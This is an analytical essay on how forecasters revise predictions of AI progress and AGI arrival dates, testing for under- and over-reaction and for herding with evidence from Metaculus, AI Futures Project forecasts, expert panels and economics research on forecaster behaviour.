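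It is too early to tell whether the panel or the company leaders forecast jobs more accurately. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The panel's median expert expects 2% more white-collar jobs at the end of 2030 than in January 2025, compared with 6.8% more if the recent trend continued. The panel was not asked how much of that slowdown would be due to AI. It also expects people with up to a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at 15 large technology companies through 2040, which is roughly the current share but half the share in 2019 and 2023. Some respondents attributed the low share to AI and others to the wider economy, so even an accurate forecast would not show the cause.

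## How forecasters revise after a surprise

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. But forecasters have revised them many times, and a pattern in the revisions can reveal a fault before the outcome is known. A forecaster who uses evidence well cannot predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects to give a higher probability next month, she already has a reason to raise it today.

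A forecaster should expect her revisions to average zero, but a rise and a fall need not be equally likely. Suppose she gives a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and a company is about to release a new model. She will raise her forecast to 60% if the model is good and lower it to 20% if it disappoints her. These numbers are consistent only if she gives the model a one-in-four chance of being good, since 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. She is then three times as likely to lower her forecast by 10 points as to raise it by 30, so her average revision is zero.

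Median dates follow this rule less closely than probabilities do. A median moves later as time passes without the event, by one month per month if the event's monthly chance stays constant. A small change in probability can also move the median by many years. In 2018, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave human-level machines a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised that to 40%. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) translates these answers into medians of roughly 2070 and 2050.

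### The error-on-revision test

Economists can test forecasters more directly, because people who forecast inflation revise their numbers every quarter and soon learn the outcome. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compared each revision of the average forecast with the error that remained after it:

outcome − new forecast = slope × (new forecast − old forecast) + unpredictable error

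A slope of zero means that revisions were the right size on average, and a positive slope means under-reaction. Suppose a group raises its forecast of a benchmark score from 40% to 50%, and the result is 60%. The group made only half the revision it needed, and if it does this every time, its slope is 1. A forecaster who goes from 40% to 70% before the same result overshoots by 10 points on a revision of 30, which gives a slope of minus one third and suggests over-reaction.

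The slope also measures how slowly information spreads. If a share λ of the forecasters keep their old numbers each quarter and the rest take in all the news, the average forecast moves only 1 − λ as far as it should, and the slope is λ/(1 − λ). Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a clearly positive slope for US inflation between 1969 and 2010, which on this model means that forecasters updated every six to seven months on average. Under another model, in which everyone updates all the time but sees only noisy evidence, the slope implies that forecasters gave new information less than half the weight it would deserve if it were exact. In both models, the group under-reacts even though each forecaster behaves sensibly.

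The group under-reacted much less after obvious shocks, such as a recession that had lasted a few quarters or the attacks of 11 September 2001. By analogy, this suggests that forecasters updated faster after ChatGPT than after a research paper like Google's on Minerva.

*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) found that individual forecasters typically over-react to news while the average forecast under-reacts. Both can be true if each forecaster over-reacts to news that she has seen and most others have not. But the economist Jeff Fuhrer, who also studied individual answers to surveys of professional forecasters and consumers, found that individuals under-react too.

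Running this test on AI would require people to forecast the same quantity at least twice before its outcome is known, and to do so for dozens of quantities that don't all depend on the same model. The earlier tournaments and surveys offer only a few cases. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament under-reacted to Minerva, raising their forecasts of MATH scores but still leaving them too low. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath moved about 40 points after OpenAI announced o3, when 30 would have been enough, but different people answered before and after. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023, made after the 2022 scores surprised him, missed slightly in both directions.

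### Metaculus dates since 2020

The longest public record of changing forecast dates comes from two Metaculus questions. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a system that can do several things a typical college graduate finds easy, including solving the mathematics section of the SAT, a college entrance test, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A single system must do everything and be able to explain how it works. The second question, about general AI, adds harder tests, such as assembling a car from written instructions and getting through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine.

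The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an article written after the release of GPT-4, gives these medians:

| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not given |
| About a year before the article | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| After GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

The median forecast date for weakly general AI moved about eight years earlier between the first two readings, a period in which OpenAI released GPT-3. It then moved almost 17 years earlier in roughly one year. During that year, in the spring of 2022, Google announced PaLM, a very large language model; OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2; and DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could chat, label pictures and play Atari games. ChatGPT followed months later. Readings a year apart can't show how much of the shift came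 from the spring models and how much from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The number of forecasters also grew from about 20 to 747, so newcomers with earlier dates may account for some of the shift. The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed also moved their forecasts earlier over much the same period.

After GPT-4, forecasters moved their median date for weakly general AI from 2042 to January 2026. That date has passed and the question is still open, so the revision went too far. If weakly general AI arrives in August 2028, they moved the date by almost 17 years when about 14 would have been right. That error is modest and much smaller than the old date's would have been, and a median should be too early about half the time.

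### Sixteen months later in eleven

A change in one median is hard to interpret, as the later history of the same question shows. The Metaculus median was October 2027 in a copy of the page archived by February 2025. The last row of the table comes from the platform's own question list in July 2026.

| Copy of the page | Median date | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| By February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | about 32 months |
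| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 months |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |

Over the 11 months from August 2025 to July 2026, the median forecast moved 16 months later. If the chance of the event were the same each month, the passage of time without the event would explain 11 of those 16 months, and a natural explanation for the other five would be bad news about AI.

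However, the forecasters had not assumed a constant chance. On 31 August 2025, their combined forecast put 25% of the probability before 9 January 2026, another 25% in the next 15 months, and another 25% in the three years after that. By the end of July 2026, about 36% of the probability lay on dates that had passed. Removing that 36% and changing nothing else would leave 64%, half of which is 32%, so the new median would be the old 68th percentile, around the middle of 2029. That is more than two years later than the old median, but the forecasters moved theirs by only 16 months.

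The move to August 2028 is no evidence that the forecasters had become more sceptical of AI, but the news of 2026 did not necessarily make them expect it sooner. Some of the early probability probably came from people who had not updated for a long time and may not have removed any dates from their forecasts either.

The size of the shift also depends on the starting date. August 2025 was a low point, and six months of the 16-month shift came in September and October 2025. Measured from the copy stored by February 2025, the median moved only ten months later over about 17 months, which is less than the time that passed.

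The resolution criteria may also have kept the forecast date from moving closer. On the betting site Manifold, one commenter on the question *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025* was betting "no" because of the Montezuma's Revenge test and the single-system rule. Leading models had gone far beyond SAT mathematics by 2026, but a laboratory gains little from proving that its best model can also finish an old video game. Angry Birds, which the 2016 survey asked about, may have remained unbeaten for the same reason. But the criteria did not change between August 2025 and July 2026, so they can explain a later median only if forecasters gradually noticed that nobody was attempting the tests.

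The other Metaculus question gives this explanation some support. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median for general AI moved eight months earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032, while the median for the weaker system moved ten months later. If forecasters had lost confidence in AI as a whole, both dates should have moved later. Forecasters had also put less probability on general AI arriving soon (a quarter of it before October 2028), so time passing without its arrival affected that forecast less.

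### Two reversals in eighteen months

A change in one person's published forecast can't come from a change in who is answering, as it can on Metaculus. In 2023 and 2024, most individuals who publish their own AGI dates moved them earlier. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later, while Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Those who revised between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier again. People define AGI differently, and some change their definition between forecasts, so the directions of their revisions are more comparable than the dates.

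OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, made early dates for AI's large effects popular around the end of 2024. By late 2025, according to the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, people expected those effects later than they had before the models existed. In January 2026 its podcast host, Rob Wiblin, published an explanation of this change. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, calls that explanation perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published", because it came out just as opinion was turning back towards earlier dates.

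Wiblin doubts that AI itself changed direction so often. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a steady rate since the first reasoning models, and GPT-5, which many people considered a flop, was exactly on trend. This suggests that people over-reacted to disappointment in the autumn and perhaps to excitement in the winter.

Forecasters can reasonably defend the winter revision. Wiblin thinks that with Claude Opus 4.5 the chance of failing at any one step of a long task fell far enough that programmers began to save time by handing over well-specified tasks. An agent can therefore become useful suddenly while its general ability improves steadily, and forecasters who did not know at what level of ability this would happen had good reason to revise sharply when it did.

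By July 2026, Wiblin had revised his forecast to a date about a year earlier. He said useful agents had come about a year sooner than he would have guessed, revenue had grown faster than he expected, and Anthropic had reported that AI was speeding up its research. Claude Mythos Preview had also put progress about three months ahead of schedule, and letting models reason for longer cost less than he had feared. He counted AI's continued weakness at messy work, such as running a café, as evidence for a later date. METR's time horizon had kept doubling every four months, as he expected, so it did not change his forecast.

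He had once expected a renaissance in mathematics done by AI, but by July he thought it had not happened. Two months later, OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. If the proof holds, he gave up a correct forecast shortly before events supported it.

Wiblin also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher in the US government, who wrote in March 2026 that "we are now around the 90th percentile" of his timelines from 2021. If he meant that he had given only a 10% chance to progress at least this fast, he was greatly surprised. That does not show that his earlier forecast was poor, because a well-calibrated forecaster should be this surprised one time in ten.

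### The AI Futures Project's dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland have left the most detailed record of how their forecast dates changed, often with their reasons. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row is calculated by applying the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

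| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
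| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Lifland's revisions before mid-2025 look like under-reaction, because he moved his median date earlier five times in a row, by 29 years in total. In 2021 he had discounted early dates because he thought people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it. He moved his median ten years earlier because of the 2022 MATH and MMLU results, and then another 12 years, which he attributes partly to GPT-4. In mid-2024 he moved it another three years earlier, at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AI sooner.

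Kokotajlo's median forecast moved about three and a half years later during 2025, far more than the passage of time can explain. He began pushing it back in February, mainly because of an argument that AI could reach the top of a benchmark and still have several gaps to close before it could replace programmers. His revisions later in the year came partly from errors in his own model, which he and his colleagues corrected that summer. He also cites METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers down.

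Some newspapers made this change look larger than it was. *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the single most likely year, but the forecasters' medians were later because the distribution had a long tail of later dates. Several articles compared that most likely year with a new median or the new model's output and treated the difference as a delay.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier, remarking, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" They had shortened their estimates of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 months (Lifland). If ten more doublings are needed, a change from 5.5 to 4 months brings the forecast date forward by 15 months. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AI would need to replace programmers from three years to one. At four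 months per doubling, this brings the date forward by about another six months. Their model doesn't assume steady doubling, so these figures are only a guide, but they show how much one person's impression of one system can change a forecast.

In August AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier and added two ways of estimating when AI could replace programmers, one based on revenue and the other on how much AI speeds programmers up. Kokotajlo's median guess was that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that AI could replace programmers once it made them 20 times as fast. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If AI had made programmers only 4% faster, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give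 3.7 years.

The two new methods gave dates close to the old one, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters chose the inputs themselves. They tried not to look at the results first, but acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views, which would cause them to under-react. The August dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which the earlier forecasts did not consistently assume, so a difference between the April and August dates could reflect this assumption rather than a change in the forecasters' views.

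If forecasters react fully to new evidence, their successive revisions should show no tendency to go in the same direction, so under-reaction can be tested before outcomes are known. By April 2026, each of the two forecasters had revised his median nine times and changed direction only twice. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, two or fewer changes would occur about 14% of the time. This is slight evidence of under-reaction, and the second forecaster's record adds little to the first's because the two work together.

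### A repeated question with a fixed date

The expert panel LEAP has repeated a question that avoids several of these problems. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked its members how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Because the date is fixed, the passage of time does not itself push the answer later. The Forecasting Research Institute compared answers from people who took part both times.

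| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Many individual forecasts changed by more than one level, in directions that partly cancel out in the average: 15% of participants raised their forecast by that much and 11% lowered it. The superforecasters' most common first choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", and the gap between them and the experts roughly halved. Superforecasters may have had more to correct, because their AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament were less accurate than the experts'. But two rounds give only one revision per person, and nobody will know the outcome before 2040.

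### Under-reaction, over-reaction or neither?

The evidence up to 2024 fits under-reaction better than over-reaction. Lifland kept revising his forecasts in the same direction, and forecasters who knew about Minerva still expected too little progress on MATH. The evidence since then fits over-reaction better, because forecasters moved their predicted dates later and then earlier again while the Epoch index rose steadily. The Metaculus median also moved too far after GPT-4, though this large correction was in what now looks like the right direction.

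None of this establishes a general habit. Two or three big surprises in a row can produce a streak of revisions even if forecasters respond well to each one. A reversal can also be reasonable, since METR's developer trial in 2025 and the agents of the following winter were real evidence for opposite conclusions. Forecasters may also have copied one another, in which case their many revisions would amount to only a few independent ones. One can say only that forecasters probably revised too little before 2023, and that some of them revised too much in 2025.

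Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can't show whether forecasters revise by the right amount, because the right amount depends on the actual date, which nobody knows. If AGI arrives in 2028, Lifland's move from 2060 to 2031 was slightly too small, and his later move to 2035 was in the wrong direction. If it arrives in 2045, the first move was about twice as large as it should have been. Even after AGI arrives, hundreds of revisions by dozens of people would be judged against a single outcome. A panel that made quarterly forecasts of the same 50 year-end results, drawn from unrelated fields, would provide better data within a year.

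## Whether forecasters copy one another

If twenty people predict human-level AI around 2030, they may have studied the question separately, or nineteen may be repeating the twentieth. Twenty separate studies would be much stronger evidence, but readers can't distinguish the two cases from the dates alone.

Similar forecasts have three possible causes. Forecasters may have seen the same public evidence, such as a new benchmark record, and drawn the same conclusion. They may have deferred to someone who knows more, which is sensible for people without time to study a question themselves. Or they may have herded, which means moving their stated forecasts closer to other people's than those people's knowledge justifies, perhaps because being wrong is less embarrassing when others are wrong too.

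Even sensible deference has a cost for anyone who averages forecasts. Ferderer and Freedman (2016), in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, explain the cost with an identity:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their forecasts

Copying can make individual forecasts more accurate on average but make the group's average forecast less accurate. Suppose a benchmark score ends the year at 60%, and four people had forecast 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. Their average forecast is 55%, which has a squared error of 25. This equals their average individual squared error, 150, minus the variance of their forecasts, 125. If the other three had copied the person who forecast 50%, the average individual squared error would have fallen to 100, but the squared error of the average forecast would have risen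 to 100.

### How an information cascade starts

In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence because other people's choices seem to outweigh it. Suppose people take turns publicly predicting whether AI will win a certain contest next year. Each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They hear the earlier predictions but not the evidence behind them.

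| Person | Private evidence | Announcements heard | Own announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | none | yes |
| Ben | yes | yes | yes |
| Clara | no | yes, yes | yes |
| David | no | yes, yes, yes | yes |

Clara's evidence offsets only one of the two earlier announcements, so she says "yes" against her own evidence. David knows that Clara would have said "yes" whatever her evidence was, so he learns nothing from her answer. He and everyone after him face the same choice she did.

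If the right answer is "no", Anna and Ben will both be misled 9% of the time and both be right 49% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, and the process starts again with Clara (assuming that people follow their own private evidence when the overall evidence is balanced). A cascade therefore settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, however many people take part. A hundred people who pooled their private evidence would almost never be wrong. As Ferderer and Freedman point out, each person in a cascade behaves rationally, but the group does not use what its members know.

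Cascades depend on people making announcements that hide their evidence. If Anna had said "70%" and Ben "84%", Clara could have said "70%", and David would have known that her evidence pointed the other way. People who forecast AI usually give a year or a probability, which makes a pure cascade less likely. But someone who hears "2030" still can't tell how much the speaker relied on their own evidence and how much on other people.

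### A model of herding in probability forecasts

Satopää, Jia and Keppo, in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, model experts who all forecast at the same time and want to be close to one another as well as accurate. Each expert has some private evidence and some evidence that everybody shares, and chooses the forecast that minimises

(1 − r) × expected error + r × expected distance from the others

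The level of herding, r, runs from 0 for an expert who cares only about accuracy to 1 for one who cares only about agreeing with the others. Distance is how much worse the expert's forecast would score if the others turned out to be right. The table applies the model's formulas to experts whose private evidence is exactly as precise as the public evidence.

| Level of herding (r) | Weight on private evidence | Gap between forecasts, compared with no herding | Average stated variance, compared with no herding |
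|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.19 | 45% | 90% | 120% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 156% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 200% |

When forecasters herd, their middle estimates are too similar because they all rely on the evidence they share. Their stated ranges are too wide because an expert who doesn't know exactly what the others will forecast loses less by giving a wider range.

Many of the AI forecasts made in tournaments had the opposite fault of ranges that were too narrow, which does not fit the model well. Forecasters who mistake repeated opinions for independent ones would become too confident and give narrow ranges, but ordinary overconfidence would have the same effect without any copying.

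### How economists measure herding

Forecasts can be close together because experts herd or because the public evidence is good, and single-number forecasts don't show which. Stated ranges can help. In the model, a herding expert states a wider range when her private evidence is far from the public evidence, while the range of an expert who cares only about accuracy doesn't depend on that distance.

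Satopää and colleagues used this difference to estimate herding in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, which covers inflation, growth and unemployment, and in a similar American survey. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* reports that the experts put about 19% of their effort into agreeing with one another. Herding rose from 1999 to 2007, fell sharply during the financial crisis and then rose again until 2019. Herding was also lower for forecasts four or five years ahead. If AI forecasters behave similarly, they might herd less when progress is fast and when they forecast distant dates, but a single crisis is weak evidence for this.

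The 19% figure also depends on the model being right. When the researchers left out one forecast at a time and predicted it from the rest, allowing for herding improved the prediction in only 45% of the 471 European cases. The share was 79% among cases with estimated herding above 0.3, so herding may be strong on some questions and absent on many others.

Different tests for copying, or herding, can give opposite results on the same data. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, studied forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar from 1995 to 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters per currency. One test checks whether forecasters revise towards the average forecast. Using the current month's average, 86% of cases suggested herding, compared with 44% using the previous month's. The current average already includes the effect of the month's news, so forecasters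 who react to the same news will seem to move towards that average even if they never look at it.

Another kind of test uses forecast errors. If a forecaster moves her forecast towards the average, the outcome will tend to lie further from the average than her forecast does. If she exaggerates her difference from the average, her forecast will tend to overshoot the outcome. Allayioti and Garratt found neither pattern in about half of the cases, and the rest showed signs of exaggeration, which economists call anti-herding, more often than of movement towards the average. They conclude that forecasters differed mainly because of their own views and random error.

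Anti-herding makes sense when only the winner gets a prize or publicity. A forecaster who agrees with everybody has to share the credit for being right, so a forecaster can benefit from giving up some accuracy for a chance to be the only one who was right. Earlier studies of Blue Chip, a long-running American survey of economic forecasters, found that members' forecasts were persistently above or below the average and that members gave the average little weight when they revised. Forecasts from the survey's independent consultants, who have the most to gain from publicity, were further from the average than those from forecasters employed by banks or manufacturers.

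Ferderer and Freedman report that the variance of Blue Chip members' forecasts of economic growth fell by more than 70% between 1977 and 2011. The average forecast for 18 to 24 months ahead became less accurate, so the forecasts probably didn't converge simply because the economy had become easier to predict. They suggest that forecasters had begun to share computer models, that economists' theories had converged, and that a prize for the most accurate member had lost value. They call part of the evidence for these explanations "largely anecdotal". Their data also end soon after the recession of 2008 and 2009, which forecasters almost everywhere missed, so a few bad years may account for much of the loss of accuracy.

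### Whose dates do AI forecasters repeat?

Nobody has measured herding among AI forecasters in this way. The idea that many of their dates come from a few people began as a suspicion. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* suggests that people treat one another's dates as independent when they all rely on, for example, the same ten people. This would make them more confident than the evidence allows, and people who talk mostly to each other would settle on similar dates without good reason.

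*Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum named the people they deferred to most on AI timelines. Two answers, "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, were each at least twice as common as any other. The next most common were Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. The respondents were volunteers from two closely linked forums and were not asked how much weight they gave each person.

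People who answered "myself" may have deferred more than they realised. One respondent wrote afterwards that a view that had felt independent came as much from "hanging around a group of people and picking up their beliefs" as from evaluating evidence. This person would have given Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates less weight if encountering them for the first time.

Deferring to Cotra was reasonable in 2022, because few people had studied the question so thoroughly. But anyone who adopted her date also adopted her assumption that algorithms improve by about 30% a year, which now looks too slow. Deference can spread one person's error through a group in this way, though it need not lead everyone to the same date. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates were more than ten years apart at the time, so their followers would have formed two clusters.

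Forecasters changed their dates together in 2025 and early 2026, but this is weak evidence of copying, because METR's developer trial and the new programming agents gave everyone the same reasons to revise. Some forecasters take the risk of copying seriously. To avoid "deference cascades", one contributor to *Broad Timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, usually states probabilities close to those they would give without deferring to anyone. Their median would be somewhat later if they fully included other people's views. But they find the two estimates hard to separate, because they formed their independent view partly by talking to many people.

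### Four months of debate, little agreement

The strongest evidence against herding comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants recorded their own forecasts, then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and revision.

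*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" after participants exchanged millions of words. People who copy one another should have converged during such an exchange. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert ended up putting the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, and the two groups disagreed most about AI. The superforecasters did revise their forecasts when they had concrete evidence, such as Minerva's score on MATH.

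Forecasters may also err by holding to their views too stubbornly. Two groups that consider each other about equally well informed should move closer together when they learn that they disagree. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody would soon prove them wrong about distant risks.

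Participants who discussed the result online gave more practical reasons for it. One often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the details. Most of this participant's teammates were anonymous usernames, and many of their notes looked hastily written. People are unlikely to copy teammates they hardly know and whose reasons they have barely read, so the tournament is weaker evidence about groups of friends or co-workers. Members of each camp could also have copied one another, since each camp discussed the questions separately before meeting the other.

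Large surveys also show a range of opinions rather than one copied view. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey disagreed widely about when machines could do all human work. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that 111 AI experts fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation. Writers on AI risk use the term often, so most of these experts probably do not get their opinions from those writers.

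### Guessing what colleagues think

People can follow a group's opinion only if they know what it is. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people how likely it was that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040. They also asked each person to guess the median answer of their professional group, and part of each person's pay depended on how accurate that guess was.

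| Group | People | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophy and other sciences | 20 | 33% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI specialists guessed that their colleagues' median answer would be 32%, which was 18 points too low. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. If the specialists had wanted to agree with their colleagues, they would have aimed for 32%, but their own answers were much higher.

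But one would expect the same result if people hide their views. Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may keep people from giving early dates in some settings, which would make such dates seem rarer than they are. The specialists may also have forgotten that people who take the subject seriously were more likely to take part. And the question was about consciousness, and AI specialists may know their colleagues' opinions on that less well than their opinions on what AI will be able to do.

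### Errors that language models share

People can also reach similar forecasts by asking the same AI systems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. For each pair of models, he calculated the correlation between their errors, where an error is the stated probability minus the outcome (1 or 0). The average correlation was 0.77, or 0.78 when he excluded questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By his estimate, consulting all three models is equivalent to consulting about 1.3 independent forecasts.

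This measure exaggerates how much the models have in common, because both models' errors on a question depend on the same outcome. Suppose two models answer every question with a random number between 40% and 60%, and half of the events happen. Their forecasts are unrelated, yet their errors have a correlation of almost 0.99. Spiro contrasts his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but the comparison means little unless both figures were calculated the same way. A better sign of a shared fault is that all three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

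Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced people's forecasts. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus forecast before the release with the one about three months later. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' answers. But both people and models tend to move towards the truth as news arrives, and once he allowed for this, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

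The test could easily have missed a real influence. It had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he measured, and few forecasters can have relied on ChatGPT in its first three months. By the summer of 2026, AI systems seemed to forecast about as well as superforecasters, so people now have better reasons to follow AI forecasts. Following them could be sensible for each person but leave the average forecast based on fewer independent opinions.

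Spiro also found that before ChatGPT, people and models tended to overestimate the same kinds of question. The correlation was 0.87, although it rests on only five categories. He infers that the models learned human biases from their training data. If so, agreement between a person and a model may only reflect shared sources.

### Data that would separate copying from shared evidence

The simplest remedy is to record private forecasts before anyone sees other people's. An organiser could then show the group's median to a random half of the participants, give everyone the same news, and ask for new forecasts. The news would move both halves, so any extra movement towards the median in the half that saw it would come from seeing the median. In a 2011 experiment that Ferderer and Freedman describe, people answered factual questions alone or after learning how others had responded. Answers varied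 less among those who knew the others' responses, and the group made larger errors.

Further evidence is needed to distinguish herding from sensible deference. If forecasters move toward others' views because others know more, their revised forecasts should prove more accurate than their original ones. If they move to protect their reputations, they should move less when they answer anonymously. The organiser could test this by asking only some participants to sign their forecasts.

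The persuasion tournament collected private first forecasts, but it had no comparison group that read the news without the debate. The LEAP panel asks the same experts for ranges on many quantities, the kind of data needed for the model of Satopää and colleagues. Most people who publish an AGI date give a single year, and any set of single years could be explained by infinitely many combinations of forecasters copying one another and relying on public evidence.
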